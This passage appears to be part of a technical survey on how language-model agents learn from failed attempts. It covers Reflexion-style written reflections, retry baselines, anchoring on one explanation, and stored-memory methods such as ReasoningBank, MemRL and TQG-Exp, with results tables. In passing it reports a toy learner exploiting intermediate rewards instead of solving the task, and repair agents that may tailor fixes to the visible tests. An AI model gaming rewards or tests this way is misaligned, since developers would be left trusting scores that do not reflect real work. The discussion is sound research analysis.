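The one-bit ceiling applies to the outcome and not to the rest of the trajectory. When a model solves a mathematics problem without tools, its trajectory contains only its own words, so the outcome is the only new information from outside. An agent's trajectory also contains the environment's replies. If Z is whatever the learner needs to know, O the replies and R the outcome, then for a given sequence of actions

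information about Z = I(Z; O) + I(Z; R | O)

The first term is the information the replies give about Z. The second is the information the outcome adds for a learner that already knows the replies, and only this term is limited to one bit.

The mug could have been in any of 16 places in the kitchen. If all were equally likely, identifying the right one takes 4 bits of information. If the agent had opened cabinet 5 with its last action and seen the mug there, the outcome would still have been 0, but the reply would have supplied all 4 bits. The outcome would have added no information, because the record already showed that the mug never reached the shelf. A method that reads the replies can use those 4 bits on the next attempt if the room resets with the mug in the same place.

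A model that reads a trajectory can also misjudge it. *DIANOIA* (2026) considers a programming task with a 40% success rate, where reliable tests give 0.971 bits about whether the program is correct. If the model instead judges its own program, accepting 10% of the wrong ones and rejecting 15% of the right ones, its verdict gives only 0.446 bits, or 46% as much. This calculation covers only whether the program is correct. A written critique might also identify the faulty line, which a pass or fail result cannot do.

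Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested whether written feedback helps in training. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted puzzles and mathematics problems, and a much larger model wrote critiques of its attempts. The small model then took the tests without critiques. Its score on logic puzzles about who is lying rose from 5.8% to 37.3% after training on outcomes alone, and to 80.2% and 88.0% after training with two methods that also used the critiques. The difference was much smaller on a standard mathematics test, where outcomes alone gave 52.6% and the two methods gave 54.8% and 56.7%.

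Song and colleagues then replaced each critique with one sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The method they tested this way did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the chance to try again. However, some of that content may have come from the larger model's own knowledge, so an agent that has to interpret its own trajectory may learn less.

Developers can also raise the limit on information by scoring tasks in more detail. If an AppWorld task has six checks, the number passed has seven possible values and can carry up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. Reporting each check separately allows up to 6 bits, and scoring each of 30 steps as right or wrong allows up to 30. The actual amounts are lower when some results are easy to predict from others. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more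 than a few of them.

More bits can also make training worse if they reward the wrong thing. In a toy experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* compared ways of teaching a learner which of n answers was right. The learner needed two episodes when it was given the right answers as labels, but with a binary reward the number of episodes grew roughly as n^0.89. A third version added rewards for intermediate steps and failed completely, because the learner exploited those rewards instead of solving the task.

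## Retrying the same task with written reflections

When the environment resets after a failed attempt, the next attempt starts with an empty history, so the agent loses what it learned from the environment's replies. A written reflection can preserve some of that information if the program adds it to the prompt for the next attempt.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion, the method that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, has three components. The *actor* is the language model that attempts the task. The *evaluator* is the verifier. The *self-reflection model* is a language model that explains failures. They work in a loop:

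1. The actor attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory, and the loop ends if the attempt succeeded.
3. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
4. The program adds the reflection to a memory, which usually holds only the last one to three so that the prompt doesn't get too long.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

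In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples from ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1 and picks up the mug, but then walks to desk 2 and twice tries to use a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The second attempt succeeds in three actions.

The advice about the order was wrong, or at least unnecessary, because the agent again picked up the mug first. The lamp's location, a fact from the trajectory, is probably what helped. A reflection can therefore be useful even if its explanation of the failure is mistaken.

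### What the original experiments found

Reflexion, using GPT-3 as the actor, solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts. The environment reports only success, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule by hand to decide when an attempt had failed. The agent stopped and reflected if it repeated an action and got the same reply for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. It therefore didn't have to notice for itself that it was stuck. A comparison agent that followed the same rule but started again without a reflection stopped improving after six or seven attempts and ended about 22 percentage points behind.

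The second test used 100 questions from HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent could search Wikipedia, and after each attempt it learned only whether its answer matched the correct one. Reflexion raised the share of questions answered correctly from 39% to 51% with GPT-4, and from 30% to 55% with an older model. Shinn and colleagues report that when the agent retried without written reflections, it never correctly answered a question it had failed on its first attempt.

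Reflexion also tested whether the agent benefits from a written explanation or only needs a record of what it did. The model received the relevant Wikipedia text, so it didn't have to search. One version saw its most recent trajectory before trying again, and another also saw a reflection. The version with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. This is evidence that the explanation helps, but it comes from single-step question answering, not from a long sequence of actions.

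Shinn and colleagues stopped their WebShop experiment after four attempts at each of 100 shopping requests because the agent showed no sign of improving. They describe its reflections there as unhelpful and conclude that Reflexion struggles with tasks that need a lot of exploration.

### Retrying without memory as a control

An agent that samples its actions will solve some tasks on a later attempt without any help. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

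1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 25% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 12 tries, and Reflexion solved the same share of ALFWorld tasks. Shinn and colleagues' comparison agent, which retried without written reflections, solved a smaller share. Without that comparison, nobody could have ruled out that retrying alone explained Reflexion's result.

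Researchers have also used this kind of control for programming. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) tested simple baselines that call the model again whenever its code fails the example tests. One of these baselines gradually makes the sampling more random. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *VRL-Bench* that this work showed resampling can match elaborate agents at writing code.

Bai and colleagues built VRL-Bench to make the same comparison for agents that operate websites. The tasks came from WebShop and MiniWoB, and the agents ran on GPT-5.4 nano, GLM-4.7-FlashX or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent had up to six attempts at a task and stopped at its first success. For each task and model, all methods shared the same first attempt, so none could benefit from a luckier start. If that attempt failed, each method processed the failure in its own way and had up to five more attempts. The control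 retried without any memory of earlier attempts.

On WebShop, the agent retried the same request, with at most 15 actions per attempt. On MiniWoB, each attempt used a new version of the same kind of task, so the agent could reuse a general approach but not details such as the exact text to enter.

Besides Reflexion, Bai and colleagues tested ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, two memory methods designed to carry lessons from one task to another. They adapted both to use only failures from the current task, so the results don't measure how well the original methods work. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts. VEX² is Bai and colleagues' own method.

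| Setting | Retry | Reflexion | ACE (adapted) | Dynamic Cheatsheet (adapted) | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 59 | 46 | 61 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 56 |
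| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 45 | 39 | 58 |

Reflexion beat retry in four of the six settings, the adapted ACE did so in five, and the adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet did so in two. Reflexion's clearest gain over retry was 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 25), on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano. It solved 19 requests that retry didn't, while retry solved 3 that Reflexion didn't. With GLM-4.7-FlashX on the same requests, Reflexion did 4 points worse than retry, but the interval runs from −12 to +4, so the true effect could be zero or slightly positive.

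The evidence of harm is stronger for the adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, it lost 11 points on WebShop (−19 to −3) and 3.3 points on MiniWoB (−6.3 to −0.3). The adapted ACE gained 14 points on WebShop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (7 to 22).

Bai and colleagues made 18 such comparisons between the three existing methods and retry, without correcting for multiple testing. If no method had any effect, about one interval in 20 would exclude zero by chance. Six of the 18 intervals excluded zero, four for gains and two for losses, so memory probably helps in some settings and hurts in others. However, the intervals only account for the choice of tasks, not for the variation from running the same agents again.

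Comparing a method only with the first attempt is also misleading, because retrying alone can produce most of the gain. On MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano solved 61.7% of tasks on its first attempt and 85.9% after up to five more with Reflexion, a gain of 24.2 percentage points. Retrying without memory gained 20.8 points.

### Longer attempts and more tokens

VRL-Bench gives every method the same number of attempts, but the methods use different amounts of computation. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, Reflexion used about 78,500 tokens per request, while the memory-free retry agent used about 21,700. With as many tokens as Reflexion used, the retry agent could have made about 15 attempts per request instead of stopping at six.

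It is unclear how much that would have helped. The first attempt failed on 72 requests. Retry recovered 11 of them in five more attempts, and Reflexion recovered 27. If retry had kept solving the same fraction of the remaining requests on each attempt, it would also have recovered about 27 by the 14th. This is probably too optimistic, since an agent tends to recover the easier tasks first. Still, extra computation might account for much of Reflexion's best result.

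Reflections also seem to make the agent take more actions in each attempt. For GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, dividing the average number of actions by the average number of attempts gives 3.6 actions per attempt with retry and 6.2 with Reflexion. A shopping agent may do better just because it looks at more pages before it buys. But GLM-4.7-FlashX also took more actions per attempt with Reflexion, 7.6 instead of 5.5, and solved fewer requests.

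### Showing the reflections less often

Bai and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of writing reflections from the effect of using them. They again used ALFWorld and HotPotQA, with GPT-4o-mini as the actor. In three versions, the model wrote a reflection after every failure, but the program showed the actor the stored reflections before only 75%, 50% or 25% of later attempts, chosen at random. Another version always showed them, and a fifth never did. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

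| How often the actor saw its reflections | HotPotQA, 5 attempts | ALFWorld, 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 49 | 76.1 |
| 75% | 45 | 81.3 |
| 50% | 49 | 77.6 |
| 25% | 46 | 76.1 |
| Never | 50 | 74.6 |

On HotPotQA, retrying without memory raised the success rate from 36% to 50%. It recovered 14 of the 64 questions that the agent had failed at first, whereas Shinn and colleagues' plain retries had recovered none. The two experiments used different models, and their agents may have differed in other ways. Either way, one can't assume that plain retries are useless on these questions. Always showing the reflections gave a small lead over retrying without memory on attempts 2 to 4 but finished at 49%. The final one-point difference could easily be chance (interval −5 to +3).

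On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections improved quickly, from 56.7% to 76.1% of tasks solved by the third attempt, and then solved no more. The agent without memory improved more slowly but was still solving new tasks on its sixth attempt. Showing the reflections 75% of the time gave the highest final success rate, 81.3%.

That schedule may not be the best one. It solved seven more of the 134 tasks than always showing the reflections did, and the interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +14.2 points. Its final lead over retry was also uncertain. Only its average success over all six attempts was reliably higher than retry's, by 7.1 points (0.9 to 13.3). On HotPotQA, the same schedule came last.

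The agent also solved different tasks under different schedules. On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that retry missed, but missed 13 that retry solved. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent has to balance using what it has learned against exploring alternatives. However, two runs of the same memory-free agent would also solve somewhat different tasks, because the agent samples its actions. The overlap between two such runs would be a useful baseline.

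### Anchoring on one explanation

Bai and colleagues explain the mixed results by saying that a reflection can *anchor* the agent to one account of its failure, when a fresh attempt might have found another way. In their example, GPT-5.4 nano was asked to buy foundation make-up in the shade MN4 on WebShop. On the first attempt, it bought a product in that shade, but the purchase failed. With Reflexion, the agent looked at a different product without that shade on its second attempt. It then returned to the original product and chose the same shade on each of the last four attempts.

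Anchoring doesn't usually mean repeating exactly the same actions, since an agent can vary its actions and still be working from the same mistaken idea. In the replay experiment, the agent repeated an earlier failed sequence in full in 37.6% of ALFWorld attempts without reflections and in 10.9% with them. None of the exact repeats succeeded, so reflections removed some attempts that were certain to fail. But only 19.5% of the attempts with a changed sequence succeeded.

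In an example from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can't interact with a piece of paper and concludes that it has the wrong name or verb for it. It keeps trying different verbs and spellings. The nine entries in its reflection memory all elaborate on the same idea, and none suggests a different kind of action.

*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) looked for new plans in 24 summaries that agents wrote after failing a visual puzzle about unscrewing bolts. All 24 attributed the failure to how the agent had carried out its plan or to what it could observe. Fifteen recommended continuing or retesting the failed plan, and none proposed a different one. Giving agents these summaries had no detectable effect on how often they completed the puzzle.

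A reflection can even describe a different task from the one the agent was given. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined records of Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. In one run the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct instructions appeared at the start of every attempt.

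Dixit and colleagues then took 16 tasks on which the agent had kept rewriting nearly the same reflection, and reran them without any memory. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with reflections. Memory may have been the obstacle in those two cases, though a single quick success could also be luck. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so removing the bad reflections was not enough for most of the tasks.

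The quality of the diagnosis seems to matter. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents that correctly explained an error were more likely to avoid it later. Agents that found the step where the error occurred but did not explain it correctly were less likely to avoid it than the other agents. This is only a correlation, and errors that are easier to explain may also be easier to avoid.

### Dividing the remaining attempts between plans

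Bai and colleagues designed VEX² to make anchoring less likely. After each failure, a language model receives the task, the general rules of the environment, the number of attempts left, and the actions and replies from every earlier failure. It doesn't see the explanations that the agent gave during those attempts. It writes a single response with four parts:

- evidence from the failed attempts about what worked and what didn't;
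- a tree of alternative plans, each marked as next, in reserve or set aside;
- a number of attempts for each plan, adding up to the attempts left;
- guidance for the next attempt.

The program passes the whole response to the actor. If the next attempt fails, the model writes a new response with one fewer attempt. The allocation is only advice, and no program checks whether the actor follows it.

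In the make-up example, five attempts remained after the first failure. The model assigned three to finding a different product for sensitive skin, two to checking the options on the original product, and none to repeating the purchase. It kept the shade MN4 because the record showed that selecting it had worked. On the next attempt, the agent found another product in that shade and succeeded.

VEX² had a higher success rate than retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 points on WebShop. The intervals for these gains exclude zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano but not for GLM-4.7-FlashX. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, VEX² solved every request that retry solved and 17 that retry missed.

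The advantage of VEX² over Reflexion is less consistent. With GPT-5.4 nano, the model in the make-up example, VEX² led by one point on WebShop, solving 11 requests that Reflexion missed and missing 10 that Reflexion solved. Bai and colleagues chose that example by a rule that required VEX² to succeed and Reflexion to fail, so it shows how VEX² can help but not how often. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, VEX² led Reflexion by 12 points on WebShop (2 to 22), because VEX² scored eight points above retry and Reflexion scored four points below it.

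VEX² used between 1.6 and 4.1 times as many tokens as retry. Its prompt also contained three worked examples of the kind of response wanted. Bai and colleagues tested the method as a whole, so the gain could come from comparing several plans, knowing how many attempts remain, leaving out the agent's own explanations, or having a more detailed prompt.

### Revising an answer without outside information

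Several other studies found that reflection helps no more than a second try, but their models had much less information to reflect on than an agent has. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models only a question and their first answer, and asked them to keep or change the answer. On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, revision changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. For four of the five models, the result was statistically indistinguishable from answering again. Revision made all five models worse at guessing the rating that went with a film review.

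Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own output, because the output contains no new information. This seems too strong. The right answer to a mathematics question follows from the question, so someone who thinks for longer can find it without learning anything new. In the same experiment, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% when they revised their answers. These models didn't benefit from a second look, but the results don't show that such a benefit is impossible.

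In a further test, Tao and colleagues told the models whether their first answer was right. Guessing among the three remaining options would correct a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, corrected 41% of its wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37%. GPT-4o did about as well as guessing, and two weaker models corrected only about 17%. The test resembles the situation of an agent that learns the outcome of an episode but remembers nothing that happened in it.

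*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on a more open-ended task: writing trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer, without copying from published tests. Three language models judged the questions. The program flagged the ones that failed, and the model that wrote them had to work out why and try again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

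Of the four ways of trying again, a written explanation of the failure did best on average, but its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. A plain request to replace the failed questions did about as well as giving the model its own keywords or step-by-step instructions. When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if the kinds of failure had been random. Here too, the models received only a verdict, with no observations about what had gone wrong.

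*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) also gave the models no outside information, but compared methods at the same number of tokens. The baseline was to answer a mathematics question several times and choose the most common answer. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, no method was reliably better than this baseline. In the original form of Reflexion, the model reflects only when it labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labelled all its answers correct, so it never reflected. A version that forced reflection did worse than repeated answering, even with the largest of the three models.

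These studies are good evidence against asking a model to check its work when it has nothing to check it against. They apply to an agent only if its trajectory contains no more information than the outcome does. In the kitchen, the agent had seen which cabinets were empty and which one it had left closed. A reflection that included this would give the next attempt information that a memory-free retry doesn't have. Tayal and colleagues similarly distinguish self-critique from critique based on tool output, and note that a model can still misread the cause of an error when a tool reports the error correctly.

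### When the agent has test results to learn from

In programming, an agent can run its code and see what fails, so researchers can measure the effects of reflections and tests separately. Shinn and colleagues tried this on 50 hard problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them without Reflexion. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, apparently because it kept changing code that was already correct. With tests it had written itself but no reflections, it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. On this small set, reflection helped only when the model had test results to reflect on.

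Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, ran a larger experiment on 75 real bugs in Python projects. The agent, GPT-5.4 mini, could run commands, edit files and see test output. After each of 181 failed attempts, they restored the original code and let the agent try again under several conditions. It fixed the bug 29.8% of the time on a plain retry, 39.2% when given a shortened transcript of the failed attempt, and 37.2% when given a lesson the model had written from the same transcript. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

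The written reflection was no better than the transcript, with a difference of −1.7 points (−8.7 to +4.9), although it required an extra call to the model. This doesn't confirm the 8-point advantage that Shinn and colleagues found on HotPotQA, where the agent with a reflection also kept its trajectory. It suggests that much of a reflection's value may come from the facts it carries over, which the agent could also get by reading the transcript.

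Memory mostly affected whether the agent edited any source file. It made no such edit in 31% of plain retries, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited a file the correct fix also changes, success rates were similar, at 44% without memory and 46% with the transcript. Plain retries might do worse partly because the agent isn't told that its first attempt failed. Ye and colleagues tested this by telling the agent only that its previous attempt had failed, and found no significant improvement. In that test, the agent fixed 12.2 percentage points more bugs with the full transcript than with the notice alone (interval 4.2 to 20.0).

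Successful repairs made with the transcript failed other tests more often, which the main results don't show. Ye and colleagues ran the successful repairs against each project's full set of tests. With the transcript, 11 of 71 repairs failed tests that the correct fix passes, compared with 3 of 67 with the lesson and 3 of 54 after a plain retry. When only repairs without such failures are counted, the gain over retry is 5.0 points for the transcript and 7.2 for the lesson, and both intervals include zero. An agent that has seen exactly how it failed the visible tests may aim its next repair at those tests, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

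Some failures were also much easier to recover from than others. Of the 181 failures, the agent fixed 17 under all five conditions of the main experiment and 63 under none. Ye and colleagues estimate that detecting a true gain of 7 points would take roughly two to six times as many bugs as they used.

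## Carrying lessons to new tasks through stored memory

The transcript of a failed repair can help an agent that tries to fix the same bug again, but most of the details are useless for a different bug. Stored text can help with a new task only if it applies beyond the attempt it came from and the program selects it from the store.

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent memories by how much they process past trajectories. Some store trajectories as they are, others store a corrected version of each one, and others store general rules drawn from many trajectories. A general rule takes up less of the prompt and applies to more tasks, but a wrong rule can also hurt performance on more tasks.

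### From written rules to ReasoningBank

*ExpeL*, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method for writing such rules. The agent works through a set of training tasks and retries its failures with Reflexion. A language model then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and writes rules that might explain the difference. It also identifies what successes on different tasks have in common. As it processes more attempts, it adds rules, edits them, and votes them up or down. On a new task, the agent receives the rules and successful trajectories from similar tasks.

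Comparing a successful attempt with a failed one gives better evidence than a single failure. If the agent finds the mug when it opens every closed cabinet and misses it when it walks past one, the comparison gives some support for writing a rule about closed cabinets. But two attempts usually differ in many ways, and the outcomes alone don't show which difference mattered.

Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successful trajectories. It stores sequences of steps that recur in them as reusable procedures, such as how to look up an order on a shop's administration pages. ACE keeps a "playbook" of short entries. One call to the model draws lessons from an attempt, and another adds or revises individual entries instead of rewriting the whole playbook, because repeated rewriting tends to lose detail. VRL-Bench tested its adapted version of ACE only on retries, not on new tasks.

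Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, store lessons from both successes and failures, and don't need a verifier. The agent starts with an empty store and takes the tasks one at a time:

1. The program turns the text of the new task into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It finds the earlier task with the closest embedding and adds the lessons from that task to the prompt.
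2. The agent attempts the task. Its instructions ask it to discuss at each step whether each lesson is relevant.
3. A language model judges the attempt. It sees the task, the trajectory, the final web page and the agent's answer, but no correct answer, and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
4. The model writes up to three lessons. After a success, the prompt asks why the approach worked. After a failure, it asks what went wrong and how to prevent it. The lessons should not be tied to particular websites or requests.
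5. The program adds the lessons to the store, together with the task and the trajectory. It never merges or deletes entries.

The same model performs the tasks, judges the results and writes the lessons. In one example, a customer wanted the date of their first purchase from a shop. Without memory, the agent looked only at the list of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it checked the full order history and found the right date.

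### ReasoningBank on WebArena

The main test used 684 tasks from WebArena, which simulates a shop, its administration pages, a software-hosting site and a discussion forum. Each attempt could take up to 30 steps. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues gave the same agent two other kinds of memory, whole trajectories (as in the Synapse method) and workflows (as in Agent Workflow Memory). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

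| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Whole trajectories | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Workflows | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

All three memories used the same retrieval and storage, so the table gives some evidence that the content of the lessons matters. If any text from a similar task were enough, whole trajectories should have done about as well. However, Ouyang and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so the table can't show how much a longer prompt alone changes the agent's behaviour.

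Extra computation is unlikely to explain ReasoningBank's gain. The agent with ReasoningBank used only about 4% more tokens per task than the agent without memory, including the tokens for judging and writing lessons. On the 187 shopping tasks, the agent without memory solved 39.0% with one attempt per task, and 42.2% when a model chose the best of five attempts. The agent with ReasoningBank solved 49.7% with one attempt.

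Learning from failures made a smaller difference. When the model wrote lessons only from successes, the agent solved 46.5% of the shopping tasks, about six tasks fewer than with the full method. Adding failures to the workflow memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because the steps of a failed attempt aren't worth copying.

The agent also solved fewer of the shopping tasks when its prompt included lessons from four earlier tasks (44.4%) than when it included lessons from one (49.7%). The most similar task is probably the most useful, and each further task adds text that is less relevant or contradicts the first.

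### Wrong labels and the lessons drawn from them

Because the judge has no correct answers to check against, it sometimes labels a failure as a success, and the model then explains the failed approach as if it had worked. On the shopping tasks, the judge agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time. To test how much these errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with simulated ones that gave the true label with a fixed probability, from 50% (chance) to 100%. Success rates were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect labels.

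This suggests that the method tolerates a mediocre judge. But if flipping three labels in ten hardly changes the result, the agent's success can't depend much on whether the model knew which attempts had worked. The model may be able to see from the trajectory what went wrong, whatever the label says. Or much of the benefit may come from general advice, such as checking the full list before answering, which a model could write after almost any attempt. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The simulated errors were also random, whereas a real judge may make the same mistake every time on a certain kind of task, and so fill the store with consistent bad advice.

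### Scoring the memories themselves

ReasoningBank retrieves lessons by similarity, and a lesson can be very similar to the new task and still be bad. Outcomes offer a way to find out which memories help. MemRL, a method from early 2026, stores the full trajectory of each past task along with a number called its *utility*. For a new task, it first finds similar entries and then ranks them by similarity and utility together. When the episode ends, it updates the utility of every entry it retrieved:

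new utility = old utility + α × (outcome − old utility)

Here α sets how fast the utility changes. With α = 0.2, an entry with a utility of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success and falls to 0.4 after a failure. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent learns only through changes to these utilities and the stored text.

Over many episodes, an entry's utility approaches the agent's success rate when that entry is in the prompt, which is not the same as how much the entry helps. Suppose the agent already solves 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. A useless entry that the program retrieves only for easy tasks will end up with a utility near 0.8. An entry that it retrieves only for hard tasks, and that raises success on them from 10% to 40%, will end up near 0.4. If both are equally similar to a new task, the program will rank the useless one higher.

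Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyse this error. Let b be the success rate without the memory, and let a be the bias caused by the tasks and other memories that happen to appear alongside it. If the utility is the average of n outcomes with variance σ², its expected squared error as an estimate of the memory's own contribution is

(b + a)² + σ² / n

More outcomes shrink the second term but not the first. For the useless memory above, b is 0.8 and a is 0, so the squared error never falls below 0.64. Yang and colleagues are most concerned about useless memories that often appear in the prompt with helpful ones. These memories share the credit for each success, which raises their utility and makes them more likely to appear again. Yang and colleagues call this the *memory-reward trap*.

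There are also few outcomes for each memory. If a store holds 1,000 memories and the program retrieves three per episode, each memory gets an average of three outcomes over 1,000 episodes. When Yang and colleagues made the program retrieve neglected memories more often, the agent solved fewer tasks.

One method keeps at most four entries per task: an established success, a more recent success, an established failure and a more recent failure. New trajectories replace old ones, so there are never more than four utilities to learn per task. Across AppWorld, ALFWorld and a third benchmark, this cut the size of the memory by 84.4% and the number of model calls by 21.1%. The method's average score was 2.9 percentage points above that of the strongest competitor tested on all three, although on AppWorld it completed slightly fewer tasks than one competitor (30.6% against 31.3%). The method limits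 how many utilities can be wrong, but it still assigns the same outcome to every retrieved entry.

### TQG-Exp and paired rollouts

*Beyond Outcome Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct solution, called TQG-Exp, which runs the same task with and without the retrieved memories. During training, the agent attempts each task eight times, four with the memories and four without. The difference in results between the two groups determines how the memories' utilities change. A memory that appears only on easy tasks therefore gains no utility if the agent does equally well without it.

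TQG-Exp also replaces the outcome with a more detailed score, called a *trajectory quality loss*. A lower loss is better:

loss = (1 − outcome) + (1 − process quality)

process quality = exp(−(length + invalid + repeats + early error))

The four penalties in the exponent each lie between 0 and 1, and the program computes them without a model acting as judge:

- *length* is 0 if the attempt was no longer than average for that task and rises to 1 for the longest attempt;
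- *invalid* is the share of actions that the environment could not accept;
- *repeats* is roughly the share of actions that copy the action, or block of actions, immediately before them;
- *early error* is 1 minus the step of the first error divided by the total number of steps, or 0 if there was no error.

The kitchen episode from the first section can serve as an example, assuming it was of average length. Three of its 30 actions were failed attempts to open the fridge, so *invalid* is 0.10. Two of those repeated the previous attempt, so *repeats* is about 0.07. If the first failed attempt was action 20, *early error* is 0.33. The process quality is exp(−0.50) = 0.61, and the loss is 1.39. A successful episode with the same faults would have a loss of 0.39, and a failed episode without them would have a loss of 1.

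The formula measures how tidy an attempt was, not how close it came to the goal. An agent that searched only the drawers, with no invalid or repeated commands, could get a perfect process quality score without going near the mug. The score can still be useful if tidy attempts are more likely to succeed, but it can't identify a bad plan that the agent carried out well.

For each group of four attempts, the program adds the average loss to the failure rate. It then rescales the two totals and subtracts the one with experience from the one without. A positive difference means the retrieved memories helped. When the agent retrieves several task-specific memories at once, they all receive the same difference, so a useless memory can get as much credit as a good one. The small groups also make the comparison noisy. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success in both groups, the observed success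 rates will typically differ by about 30 percentage points by chance, so it takes many tasks to get a reliable utility estimate.

### Why the ranking of methods changes

Zhang and colleagues compared TQG-Exp with four other memory methods on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Each method had 100 training tasks per benchmark and up to 30 actions per attempt. The table gives the average success rate over three attempts at each test task. The ALFWorld figures are for rooms that don't appear in the training tasks. MemP stores procedures and revises them after feedback, and DeltaMem stores only how each new experience differs from earlier ones.

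| Method | ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-Flash | WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop, Qwen3.5-Flash | ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 74.9 | 70.4 | 42.3 | 51.7 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 75.4 | 79.6 | 39.7 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| MemP | 88.1 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| DeltaMem | 79.9 | 76.4 | 48.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 54.7 |
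| MemRL | 90.3 | 85.8 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 57.7 |
| TQG-Exp | 90.8 | 89.1 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 77.7 |

ReasoningBank had beaten the other memory methods on WebArena, but on WebShop both DeepSeek and Qwen scored two or three points lower with it than without memory. There were only 100 test requests, so a drop that small could easily be chance, but the method clearly didn't help there. On the same requests, MemRL gained 31 points with DeepSeek and 23 with Qwen, while MemP lost six points with one model and gained almost nine with the other.

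Retrying alone doesn't explain the gains of the two best methods. With DeepSeek on WebShop, the memory-free agent solved 52% of requests within three attempts, while MemRL solved an average of 73.7% per attempt. MemRL's single-attempt rate was higher than the memory-free agent's three-attempt rate on every benchmark with both models, though ReasoningBank's usually was not.

MemRL and TQG-Exp both show the agent complete trajectories of similar tasks. In WebShop, these may be more useful than general advice because they show which buttons to press in what order, and many requests call for nearly the same sequence. MemRL uses about 205,000 tokens per WebShop episode, compared with 56,000 for TQG-Exp and 47,000 for the agent without memory. TQG-Exp also needs 8,000 training episodes for each benchmark, from eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in each of ten passes. The other methods kept the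 settings from their original papers, so they may have had fewer training episodes.

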